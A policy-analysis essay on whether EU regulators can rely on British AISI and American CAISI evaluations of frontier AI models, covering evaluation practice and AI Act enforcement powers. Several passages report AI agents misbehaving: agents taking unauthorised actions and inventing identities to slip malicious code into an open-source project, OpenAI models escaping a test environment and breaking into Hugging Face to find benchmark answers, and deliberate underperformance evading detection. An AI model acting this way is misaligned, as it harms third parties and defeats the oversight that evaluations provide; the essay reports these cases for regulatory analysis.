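# Whether European regulators can rely on US and UK government evaluations of frontier AI models

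## Who tests frontier AI models and what it means to rely on a test

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Such a model can write software, answer hard questions in biology and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The same abilities can help someone break into a network or make a weapon, so several governments test these models. These tests, called evaluations, measure what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. Safeguards are measures, such as refusal training and filters, that stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. When an outside body evaluates a model before the developer releases it, this is called pre-deployment testing.

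Britain set up the first government body to test frontier AI models in 2023, and the United States followed within months. The European Union began with a law, the AI Act, which it adopted in 2024. The Act puts the most capable models in a category called "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" and gives their providers extra duties in testing, risk reduction, incident reporting and security. The European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. Nearly all the leading models are American, and British and American officials have often examined them before release. European regulators now have to decide how much they can rely on other governments' tests.

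### The bodies involved

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a British government research organisation. It grew out of the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park and has been part of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, since the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* of July 2026. Developers give it access to their models voluntarily. According to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026), Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament in July 2026 that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI all let AISI see their recent core models before release, and he did not rule out legislation later. AISI is not a regulator, as techUK (2024), the British technology industry's trade association, stressed in an early briefing. It can warn a company or ministers that a model is dangerous, but it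 cannot stop the release.

Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce. The centre was officially renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence following President Trump's campaign to replace "AI" with "SI" (Hendrix, 2026, *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*), but its published assessments still use the old name. CAISI, too, works through voluntary agreements, and it cannot fine a developer or block a model. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced further agreements, under new terms, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It also reported more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.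 CAISI's official duties, listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, bear directly on Europe because they include representing American interests abroad to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

Unlike AISI and CAISI, the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, regulates frontier models. It can demand information from a provider, evaluate a model and require the provider to reduce a risk. Fines run up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission can fine a provider merely for refusing an information request (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). After a run of safety incidents in summer 2026, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even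 recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

So far the AI Office has visibly used the mildest of these powers. On 24 August 2026 it sent its first formal requests for information, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers. Providers can show that they meet their duties by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary code that the EU published in July 2025, or in some other way. In either case, the AI Office first receives documents, and testing the model itself is a further step.

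ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, advises EU institutions and member states, helps them respond to attacks and prepares certification schemes for digital products. It is a separate agency with its own founding law, not a European AISI, though it is easily mistaken for one because so much testing of frontier models concerns cyberattacks. It does not enforce the AI Act's rules on models, and those rules give it no power to make a developer hand over a model. Any access it gets depends on the developer's consent, and it would have to refer any alarming finding to the AI Office.

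### How a government evaluation runs

Evaluators first choose a threat, meaning a harm and a way a model might contribute to it. CAISI's remit includes cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The AI Security Institute lists a wider set of research areas, including whether a model could evade human control or sway people's views. The choice of threat limits what the results can show, so even a good evaluation of hacking ability gives no information about manipulation.

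Next, the evaluators turn the threat into tasks with outcomes they can check. A cyberattack task might be to find a flaw in a program, or to break into a practice network that the evaluators have built. A biology task might be a set of laboratory problems to which experts know the answers. These tasks stand in for real attacks, which would be too dangerous to test directly. They also let evaluators compare results over time. Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* that, according to AISI testing published in May 2026, the hacking tasks that leading models can finish dependably had been getting twice as long every five months since late 2024, and that most of the newest models were well above that trend.

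Then the evaluators need access to the model. Under a voluntary arrangement, they negotiate with the developer over which version they get, for how long, and with which protections switched off. Once they have the model, much of the work is elicitation, which means using prompting, tools and computing time to bring out its full ability. A model with one attempt and no tools may fail a task that it would complete with a working computer and twenty attempts. Weak elicitation therefore produces a low score that makes the model seem safer than it is.

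Tests that AISI ran on 25–28 July 2026 give an idea of what strong elicitation looks like. AISI tested AI agents, which are models that act through software tools over many steps with little human input. To measure their maximum capability, AISI gave them internet access and turned off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that detect and block hacking requests. eWEEK rightly noted that this limits how far the results apply to ordinary customers, who get the model with its filters on.

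Evaluators then score the model. Because its behaviour varies between runs, they repeat each task and count the outcomes, and they also read the records of what it did. In those July tests, AISI reviewed 122 runs and found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of them. Agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried and failed to plant malicious code in a real open-source project, inventing online identities to persuade a maintainer to approve it. AISI stopped the activity, investigated and published the results.

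A score can also mislead because the model cheated. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that during one of its own cyber evaluations its models had exploited an unknown flaw in the test infrastructure, reached the internet and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They were looking for the answers to the benchmark. Passing this way is evidence of hacking ability, but little evidence of the ability the task was designed to measure.

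After scoring, the evaluators report to the developer and to their own government. Most of the practical benefit of a voluntary system comes from the report to the developer. In an opinion article for CEPA, a Washington think tank, Marta Granados Hernández writes that AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and that all of them were fixed before the model's release in 2025. CAISI shares its work with a task force of experts from several government agencies, and AISI lists informing allied governments as one of its purposes.

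The public sees only part of these evaluations. According to techUK, AISI planned from the start to publish only some of its results, withhold proprietary and security-sensitive material, and keep the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could game the tests. It has still released much of its testing software, including the widely available Inspect framework. CAISI also published assessments, but the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) that it had stopped making its research public by November 2026. An official in Brussels therefore reads foreign evaluations shaped by many choices that other people made, and sometimes has no evaluation to read.

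### What evaluators get to see

Evaluators with only an account can test the public product without anyone's permission. This shows what an ordinary customer can get from the model with its filters in place. Most outside assessments still rely on public products and public information, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of AI companies. The weakness of such testing is that when a model refuses to write an attack, for example, the tester does not know whether it could have written one for someone who found a way around the refusal.

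Evaluators therefore benefit from having a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed, which NIST says developers "frequently" supply to CAISI. With only that version, they can measure the model's underlying ability but learn very little about how well the safeguards work. If they also have the version with full safeguards, they can measure how much of that ability the safeguards block.

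An evaluator who can read a company's internal documents can also judge the company's conduct and learn about systems that it uses in-house and has never sold. These documents include records of how the company trained the model, its own test results, incident logs and plans for handling risk. Access goes furthest when evaluators work inside the company. The European Commission's *Call for participants* for a January 2027 workshop describes "embedded evaluation", in which qualified outsiders get "employee-like access" to a provider's models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. The Commission's AI Office is still asking experts how long such access should last and what the evaluators should be free to publish.

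Brundage and colleagues describe four assurance levels. At the lowest, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the second, auditors use more non-public information and assess the company as a whole. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

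Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines, study its inner workings and retrain it so that it no longer refuses any request. Companies with closed models guard their weights closely because a thief could do the same. Other companies publish theirs. CAISI has assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released with open weights in June 2026, and the AI Security Institute found that its hacking ability matched that of closed frontier models from four to seven months earlier. Any European authority with enough computers could run the same tests. The difficulty over access concerns closed models, most of which are American.

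### Three ways to use another government's test

Suppose AISI publishes a report on a new American model sold in Europe. In this invented case, the model broke into a practice company network, from start to finish, in six out of ten attempts with the developer's filters off. AISI concludes that the model would seriously help someone planning a cyberattack.

The AI Office could treat the report as a warning and ask the provider whether its own tests had shown the same thing, which safeguards protect the version on sale in Europe, and whether anyone had bypassed them. The Office would then base any later decision on the answers, or on a test it arranged itself. If AISI had made a mistake, the result would be some weeks of unnecessary correspondence. The Commission already does this after incidents. In November 2026 it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where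 these had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result, according to a report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

Alternatively, the Office could use the report as evidence in place of its own cyber evaluation. It would consider the six successes in ten alongside the provider's documents and decide for itself whether the risk was acceptable. For that, its officials would need much more than a published summary, including the exact version of the model, the tools it had, the time allowed, and what counted as success. They would also have to find out what the filters do for European customers, because AISI had turned them off. If the provider disputed the figure, the Office would have to defend an experiment that it had not run.

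Or the Office could accept the finding without reviewing the tasks or the scoring. It would then treat "serious help" as an established fact and decide only how to respond, perhaps by ordering the provider to strengthen the safeguards or to keep the model off the market until it had done so. In effect, the British evaluators would have decided how much help counts as serious.

Reliance means that the Office gives weight to another authority's evaluation, as a warning or as replacement evidence, but makes its own decision. Recognition means that it accepts the finding as settling the matter. How far EU law permits either is a separate question, but recognition also has a practical problem. According to techUK, AISI intended its evaluations as early signs of potential harm, not as designations of a system as "safe" or "unsafe", so they might contain no verdict for another authority to adopt.

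If AISI had found that the model gave attackers no serious help, the report would prompt no questions as a warning. The Office could still use it as evidence instead of running a test, or accept the finding and close the case. If the finding were wrong, the error could go unnoticed until somebody used the model in an attack, whereas a false alarm tends to be discovered because the provider has every reason to contest it.

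European policymakers have three broad options. Some want the AI Office to rely on British and American tests, because AISI and CAISI already have access and experience. Others want the EU to build its own testing capacity, so that enforcement does not depend on what other governments choose to test or share. A third group would divide the testing among allied governments and let the AI Office rely on foreign results that meet conditions set in advance.

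## What EU law lets the Commission do with another government's findings

The AI Act does not give legal effect to a foreign government's evaluation of a general-purpose AI model, nor does it forbid the Commission to use one. The Commission may therefore rely on British or American findings, but it has no legal basis for recognising them as conclusive. In practice, a foreign report can help the Commission open almost any inquiry, but can seldom support a final decision without further European work.

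### Foreign assessors under Article 39

The Act's one rule on foreign assessors applies to high-risk AI systems rather than frontier models. High-risk systems are applications in sensitive fields such as medicine, hiring and policing. Some of them need a certificate from a "notified body", an independent organisation that a member state has designated to check products against EU requirements before sale. Article 39 lets bodies from outside the EU do this work if the EU has an agreement with their country and they meet the same standards as European bodies, or equivalent ones.

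A foreign body working under Article 39 applies EU requirements, so a manufacturer cannot use that article to present a test that a foreign government ran for its own purposes and by its own criteria. General-purpose models have no notified bodies, because their providers need no certificate before release. The regulation of 8 July 2026 amending the Act, published on EUR-Lex, left Article 39 and the enforcement articles for models unchanged. Recognising AISI or CAISI results would require another amendment or an international agreement that the Union concluded for that purpose.

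### How a report can start an inquiry

The invented AISI report on an American model that broke into a practice network could formally reach the AI Office through the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who support enforcement of the Act. Under Article 90, the panel may send a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level". The alert must give facts and reasons, and it may include information that the panel gathered on its own initiative, so the panel could attach the British report. At least a simple majority of the members must agree, according to the panel's rules as reproduced by Springlex (2025), a legal reference site.

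AISI cannot send an alert itself. The panel would also have to show how the findings apply in the EU, for instance by showing that the model is on sale there with filters no stronger than those AISI had studied. After receiving an alert, the Commission may use its investigative powers but does not have to.

The Commission does not have to wait for the panel, because Article 91 lets it ask a provider for the documentation that the Act requires and for any further information it needs to assess compliance. A foreign report helps the Commission ask precise questions. The most useful request may be for the report itself, since evaluators give their findings to the provider, which often holds a fuller version than the public does. A private confidentiality agreement with AISI would probably be a weak excuse for refusing, because ignoring a request can lead to a fine. Classified material is harder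 to obtain, since a company might commit a crime in its home country by handing it over. Article 91 gives the Commission no power over AISI or CAISI, so they can decline if it asks for their data.

Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model itself, after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Office may do so to check a provider's compliance if the information from an Article 91 request is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, "in particular" after a qualified alert. Because "in particular" does not make an alert a requirement, the Office could act on a foreign report without one. It could also use the report to decide which tasks to repeat first.

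Neither Article 92 nor its implementing rules set a minimum amount of new testing. The Office could try to meet the requirement by re-analysing AISI's records and repeating a few test runs on the version sold in Europe. If it merely endorsed the British report, it would have much more trouble arguing that it had conducted an evaluation.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission demand access to source code, model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and anything the provider's own employees can use. The Commission can also set minimum speeds and order the provider to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators did. AISI and CAISI have to negotiate for access of this kind. The Commission published a draft in March and adopted the final version on 20 July, and the regulation took effect on 10 August.

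In April, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, welcomed the draft's access powers in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026). Uuk pointed to an evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model by METR, an independent testing organisation. METR had acknowledged that its set-up could not reliably detect a model that deliberately underperformed.

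Uuk also wanted the text to guarantee access to versions of a model without its safety measures. The final regulation does not mention such versions, but it forbids constraints that "materially impede an appropriate evaluation", which probably has the same effect. The regulation also leaves out his request that the Commission publish summaries of its evaluations, so it does not oblige the AI Office to be more open than AISI.

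The Commission may also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. This is the closest thing in the Act to a formal role for AISI. The Commission can choose experts through a public call, from a standing list, from the scientific panel or through ordinary procurement. When judging their independence, it must consider shared ownership, staff or resources, and any contracts with providers over at least the previous 12 months. If AISI's access agreements are contracts, they would count against AISI but not automatically exclude it.

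The listed factors concern ties to companies, not governments, so CAISI's duty to guard American technology against foreign regulation would not fall under any of them. But the Act separately requires experts to be objective, and a provider's competitors could fairly question CAISI's objectivity.

Uuk considered the draft's independence rules too narrow. He noted that the European Medicines Agency bars its experts from having worked for the industry in the past three years, and he wanted the Commission to consider research funding, computing access and institutional dependence as well. Under his version, an institute that sees unreleased models only with the developers' consent would have to explain more. The final text keeps the narrower list but requires each expert to declare interests, a requirement he had found missing from the draft.

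If AISI accepted such an appointment, it would work under the Commission's mandate and confidentiality rules, so the result would be a European evaluation by British staff. The appointment would not raise the legal status of AISI's earlier tests.

### Orders, urgent measures and fines

Article 93 sets the strictest limit on the use of foreign findings. The Commission may ask a provider to reduce a systemic risk where "the evaluation carried out in accordance with Article 92" has raised serious and substantiated concern. Even a thorough British report does not meet that condition, so the Office has to do its own evaluation or have one done.

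The same article attaches no such condition to the most drastic measure, restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. For that, the Commission need only show that the measure is "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, the article would let the Commission withdraw a model on the strength of a foreign report but not use the same report to require a better filter. I doubt that a court would accept this result, because EU measures must be proportionate and the Commission could have made the milder option available by running a test.

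The Commission can avoid this difficulty by negotiating with the provider. Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and if the provider offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that promise binding. A credible AISI report could be enough to prompt such an offer, because most providers would rather help word a promise than face months of investigation.

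Under its implementing regulation, the European Commission can make more use of a foreign report in an emergency. Where there is an urgent risk of serious damage, the Commission may order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It needs a prima facie finding of infringement, meaning evidence that looks sufficient at first sight, but the regulation does not require an Article 92 evaluation first. The report would still have to point to a breach of the Act, because a model can be dangerous even when its provider has complied with the law.

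Uuk supported this power but wanted the text to let the Commission use it after proceedings had begun and to confirm that it covers models already on sale. The final version makes neither change.

Article 94 gives providers the procedural rights in the EU's general law on product checks. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure and normally give the provider at least ten working days to respond, though it can shorten or skip this period in urgent cases. To state exact grounds, the Commission would have to explain which duty the provider had breached and what evidence showed it, so citing a partner government's warning would not be enough.

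To fine a provider under Article 101, the Commission must prove that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. It first sends preliminary findings, and the provider has at least 21 days to answer in up to 50 pages, plus annexes. A foreign capability test is of limited use in proving intent or negligence, because it measures the model and provides little evidence of what the provider did.

The correspondence around the test could matter more. If AISI told a developer in March about a way around the developer's safeguards, and the developer left it out of the risk documents it sent to the Commission in May, AISI's message would be strong evidence that the omission was at least negligent. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, and each formal step, even a request for documents, restarts that period, up to a maximum of ten years. A report can therefore become relevant long after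 the model it describes has left the market.

### Tests that the provider submits

A provider can also bring a foreign test into a case. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate their models and to assess and reduce the risks. Signatories to the Code of Practice also commit to having qualified, independent outsiders test the model. They can skip outside testing if the model is comparable to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early for testers and found nobody suitable.

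The AI Office is developing a system for scoring independent external evaluators. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations on 15 July 2026 and published its response to their comments in October. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, evaluators should know the field of risk, have the skills to test models, and be free from the provider's "managerial, financial or operational influence".

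Those criteria do not rule out a government institute. AISI should do well on expertise, and the British state funds the institute. It is less clear whether the developer has operational influence over AISI, because AISI depends on the developer for access. The AI Office has not decided whether that dependence matters, and it describes its current views as open to change.

If AISI qualifies, its test would help the provider show that it had kept its commitment to outside evaluation. The Commission could still find the testing inadequate or the remaining risk too high. The Code also does not require a company to choose AISI. Martino Lena notes in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) that Anthropic gave AISI no access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release.

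She also argues that the Code specifies the stages at which providers must disclose information but lets them decide much of what is relevant and how to describe it. One of her examples is OpenAI's decision to count refusals as successes when measuring what GPT-6 Astra could do. OpenAI disclosed this cautious choice but presented it as if it were just part of the method. An official who receives an AISI result inside a provider's documents would have to look for such choices made by the institute as well as the company.

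The Commission cannot easily turn the Code's commitment into a general duty. The original Act let it give a code of practice general validity across the EU, but the 2026 amendments removed that provision. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes its assessment.

### Secret findings

If CAISI tells the Commission in confidence that a model has an alarming capability, and the US government has classified the details, can the Commission base a decision on evidence that the provider cannot contest and a court cannot see?

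The Commission can certainly use another government's warning as a lead. It must state its purpose and reasons when it requests access under Article 92, but it could probably say that it was investigating attacks on power grids without naming the source of its concern. It could then run its own test and base its decision on a result it can show to everyone involved.

The Commission faces a problem if it wants to cite the secret finding itself. Under the implementing regulation, the provider receives every document that the preliminary findings mention, with business secrets and other confidential information redacted. A small group of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts working for the provider normally gets the whole file unredacted, but must not pass on what they read.

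In exceptional circumstances, the Commission may withhold a document even from that group, if the harm disclosure would cause to whoever submitted it outweighs the document's importance for the provider's defence. The regulation therefore lets the Commission base a decision partly on evidence that nobody on the provider's side has read. But withholding a document is harder to justify when the case depends heavily on it, because the provider then needs it more for its defence.

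The regulation also excludes access to the confidential information of the Commission, national authorities and "other competent authorities". It is unclear whether AISI or CAISI counts as one of these other authorities. Neither has a role under the Act, and a parallel rule in the 2026 amendments, which covers AI systems rather than models, applies only to EU bodies and member state authorities. Even if one of them does count, the regulation's exclusion does not stop the Commission from disclosing whatever it needs to prove an infringement.

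The rules on submitting documents would do little to reassure a foreign government. Anyone who voluntarily supplies a document for proceedings agrees that the Commission may give access to it on the terms just described. If the supplier claims confidentiality, the Commission can override the claim where it sees a stronger interest in disclosure. The supplier has one week to object, and the Commission must then give at least another week's notice. Governments, however, usually share classified material on the understanding that whoever produced it controls who else may see it. Recital 167 of the AI Act calls on authorities to protect national security and classified information, but the implementing regulation has no special procedure for classified foreign findings.

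The AI Office may also face limits on what it can share with foreign evaluators. To check a secret finding, it might want to show CAISI the provider's confidential test records. Article 78 allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with the "regulatory authorities" of other countries if it has an agreement with them guaranteeing adequate confidentiality. AISI and CAISI are not regulators, so on a literal reading Article 78 would not cover them even with such an agreement, and the Office would need the provider's consent or another legal basis.

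The EU's courts limit how far the Commission can rely on another government's findings, because Article 101 lets them cancel, reduce or increase a fine. The *Kadi* judgment of 2013 concerned a Saudi businessman whose assets the EU had frozen after a United Nations committee listed him as a terrorism suspect. The Court of Justice accepted that security reasons may justify keeping evidence from the person concerned, but held that the judges must be able to examine it. If the authority cannot produce the evidence, the court decides on what it has before it. The EU institutions had produced nothing to support the allegations, and they lost. The courts would very probably cancel a fine whose only support was a CAISI finding that the judges could not read.

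### The first requests and the problem of unreleased models

None of this has yet come before a court. The AI Office titled its August requests "Simple request for information", though Mätzler warns that they were less simple than the title suggests.

Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews report, describes requests to both companies about two incidents that summer. In one, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. In the other, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents that the AI Office judged insufficient. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, told a summit in Dublin that the requests dealt with "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used".

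Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents at all. The dispute is over models that escape a testing environment, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. But under one of its recitals, providers of models with systemic risk should take measures along the model's "entire" lifecycle, and Stan reported in August that the Commission could evaluate models before release. Recitals help to interpret a law but cannot override its articles, so the exemption is the stronger argument where it applies. It is weaker for a company that already sells the same model in Europe and is still testing it.

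The outcome matters for foreign evaluations because AISI and CAISI do some of their most valuable work before release. If the exemption covers that period, the Commission could learn from AISI that an unreleased model was dangerous but be unable to demand documents about it until the developer launched it in Europe.

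## The case for relying on British and American testing

People who want Europe to rely on AISI and CAISI think the two institutes have a head start that would be hard to match. Testing a frontier model takes people who understand how such models work and also know a subject such as virology or network intrusion, and few people know both.

### A few hundred people

In a January 2026 proposal for independent audits, Brundage and colleagues estimated that the non-profits and government institutes specialising in safety tests of frontier AI have "only a few hundred full-time employees". They used public information about the main organisations. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models, had 15 to 20. AISI reported more than 100 technical staff. They gave no headcount for CAISI but wrote that it had far fewer resources than AISI.

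Those figures add up to about 140 to 170 people, so the rest of the "few hundred" must work at CAISI and at smaller organisations that the estimate does not count individually. The estimate is good enough to show the order of magnitude, but it leaves out the developers' own safety teams and treats all of AISI's technical staff as evaluators, though some of them do other research.

Even if the true number were twice as high, a new European institute would have to recruit from much the same pool. AISI alone employs more than half of the people in the published figures. The eight private evaluators that founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025 to agree on shared standards are all in the United States or Britain. A European institute that hired ten experienced people from London might therefore weaken a team whose work already benefits Europeans.

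This argument is stronger for the next year or two than for the next ten. Brundage and colleagues think auditors could probably offer broad coverage at the lower levels of assurance by bringing in people from other fields, and they recommend training and accreditation to increase the supply of auditors.

### What AISI and CAISI can offer

The AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and had access agreements with the major developers, according to DSIT (2026), the British science and technology ministry to which AISI belonged until July. The number of models is probably higher by now, because AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* already reported more than 30 in December 2025. AISI puts its funding at £66 million a year and has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of computing in Britain's public supercomputing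 programmes.

It is harder to say how many flaws AISI has led developers to fix. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament in March, Narayan (2026) referred to "a large number" of vulnerabilities. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, write that AISI found "dozens" before release. The clearest example is still the biological-weapons weaknesses that OpenAI fixed in GPT-5. In the CEPA opinion article that describes this case, Granados Hernández writes that AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. This is good evidence that AISI finds flaws developers miss, but also a reason not to assume that a model is safe after AISI has tested it.

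The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent British research body, reviewed this record in July 2026. It concluded that AISI had built world-class technical capacity but still depended on companies' voluntary cooperation and had little connection to regulatory action, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted a British regulator that could compel access to models and set conditions for their release.

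Supporters of reliance could cite the Ada Lovelace Institute's criticism of AISI in their favour, because the AI Office has the powers that AISI lacks but very little experience of finding flaws. The institute was writing about British law, however, and did not suggest that the EU should make up for AISI's lack of powers.

CAISI is much smaller than AISI. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press report on ABC News. It has lost staff, and it went through two directors in 2026, one of whom lasted only days. The head of NIST is now also its acting director. CAISI had reported more than 40 evaluations by May, but this figure is not comparable with AISI's 30 models because an institute can run several evaluations on one model.

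CAISI has close ties to the developers and to the American security agencies. Brundage and colleagues list its pre-release tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models, along with AISI's, among the few examples of outsiders getting more than ordinary access. Counting the three agreements it signed in May, CAISI has had working arrangements with five of the main American-owned developers. It can also call on its interagency task force, and since June the US government has run a classified benchmarking process, which Granados Hernández mentions.

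Classified knowledge matters because evaluators need to understand a threat to test for it well. A company can see that its model answers a question about growing a pathogen, but a government that has followed real weapons programmes is better able to judge whether the answer would get someone past a step at which others have failed. The European Commission has no intelligence service and would have to ask the member states for such help.

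Miles Brundage, the former OpenAI policy researcher who led the auditing proposal, wrote in September that AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The budgets support his view, but they don't measure access to secrets, and CAISI may well have better access.

The two institutes also work together. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) published a joint assessment with CAISI of the Chinese model Kimi K3, which found that the model was worse at hacking than the leading closed American models. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up AISI, told CEPA that the partnership was "very robust" because it rests on the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing arrangement between the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand that includes no EU country.

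### Why developers let them in

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, was unusually good at hacking, and gave a preview version to a small group of mostly American companies instead of releasing the model publicly. AISI also got access, but the Commission did not, despite asking for weeks.

Harry Law, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, told Schaefer (2026), in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, that Anthropic may have wanted only the best outside testers to see the model, while limiting the risk of leaks and "bureaucratic drag". He said that AISI had a proven record and that the AI Office was "an unknown quantity".

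From a developer's point of view, it is reasonable to limit the number of outside testers. Each additional tester is another place from which a dangerous model, or a description of how to misuse it, could leak. Testers also take up the time of engineers who are busy preparing a launch. A developer that has worked with AISI on earlier models knows how its staff handle secrets and whether their findings are worth the effort.

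But Law's explanation is incomplete. Schaefer also reports that the White House opposed giving Mythos to more users on security grounds, which could have kept the AI Office from getting access however competent its staff were. Days earlier, OpenAI had agreed to share its most advanced cyber model with the AI Office, so at least one big developer was willing to work with the office even though it was an unknown quantity.

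Developers also have reason to prefer AISI because it cannot fine them. When AISI finds a dangerous flaw, it helps the company fix it, whereas the AI Office might open a formal investigation. Some of the trust that makes AISI's results valuable may therefore depend on those results not going straight to a regulator.

### One deep test before release

Suppose that an experienced team would need four weeks to find a way past a new model's biological safeguards. A team given four weeks with the model finds the weakness, and the developer fixes it before launch. If four governments instead each send a team for one week, all four may report that the safeguards held. Supporters of reliance think Europe faces this kind of choice.

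Some evidence supports relying on British and American testing. AISI warned in July that cheap tests can understate what a model can do and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). Brundage and colleagues report that outside evaluators also have little time with a model, rarely more than a few weeks and often only days. Several governments could hardly take turns in that time, and if they all tested at once, they would compete for the developer's help.

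Testing a model before release also does more good than testing it afterwards. Developers generally sell the same model in many countries, so when OpenAI fixed the weaknesses that AISI had found in GPT-5, European users got the safer version without any action by European authorities. A test after release can still lead to a fix, but by then someone may have used the flaw. If the developer has published the model's weights, it cannot take back copies already downloaded.

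AISI and CAISI would look for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards before launch. The AI Office could then concentrate on what only a regulator can do, such as demanding a company's risk documents, following up incidents and checking that a promised fix had reached European customers. It would not have to pay for its own laboratories to repeat the British and American tests.

The four-week example assumes that there is one important flaw and that it takes a long time to find. If a model has many different flaws, four teams using different methods might find more of them than one team would. The argument also fails if the European version of a product has different filters, or if the developer learns of a flaw and decides not to fix it. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee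 action when AISI and a company disagree about how safe a model is.

### How far its supporters would go

Granados Hernández makes the fullest case for relying on British testing. She argues that governments will need an independent appraisal when the next crisis comes and that London is, "for now", the best place to get one. She does not make the same case for CAISI, because in her view other governments do not want to depend on classified American assessments. She concedes that AISI does not cover every threat and points to METR and Apollo Research for some of the others. She wrote as a Google public policy fellow at CEPA, and Google is one of the companies whose models AISI tests.

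Cavanaugh and Camilleri also prefer Britain, because AISI belongs to neither of the two AI superpowers and so could be an "honest broker". But they want AISI to depend less on pre-release access to models and do more to support British testing firms and verification research. A European regulator who took their advice would probably rely more on British tools and methods than on a steady supply of British test results.

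The British government has asked for less than either. Technology secretary Liz Kendall said in April that many countries wanted to learn from AISI's work and that Britain would work with France, Germany and Canada, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Countries that learn from AISI could need it less.

Others would give the United States the leading role. Granados Hernández reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI has called for an American-led forum to set standards, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has supported an American standards body. OpenAI has also urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. In one respect this goes further than relying on AISI, because Europe would use American criteria for what counts as dangerous as well as American test results. However, both men run companies that CAISI tests, and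 their proposals were about standards, not about whether the EU should accept CAISI's findings.

Brundage and colleagues accept that there are too few evaluators but do not want governments to do most of the testing. They doubt that most governments can hire and retain enough specialists or keep up with the technology. They would leave most of the work to private auditors under public supervision, with standards that several governments endorse. The AI Office could then rely on an American auditor without relying on the American government.

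None of these people proposes recognition, and Bradley doubts that any single evaluator could set global standards. At most, their arguments support the AI Office using British results, and perhaps American ones, in place of its own tests wherever those institutes are strong, while still making every decision itself.

### What would have to be true

Even that position depends on several assumptions:

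- Developers keep showing their models to AISI and CAISI before release. AISI lost early access for 17 days this autumn, after a request from the White House. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, calls any British AI strategy that relies on AISI for more than two years "unserious".
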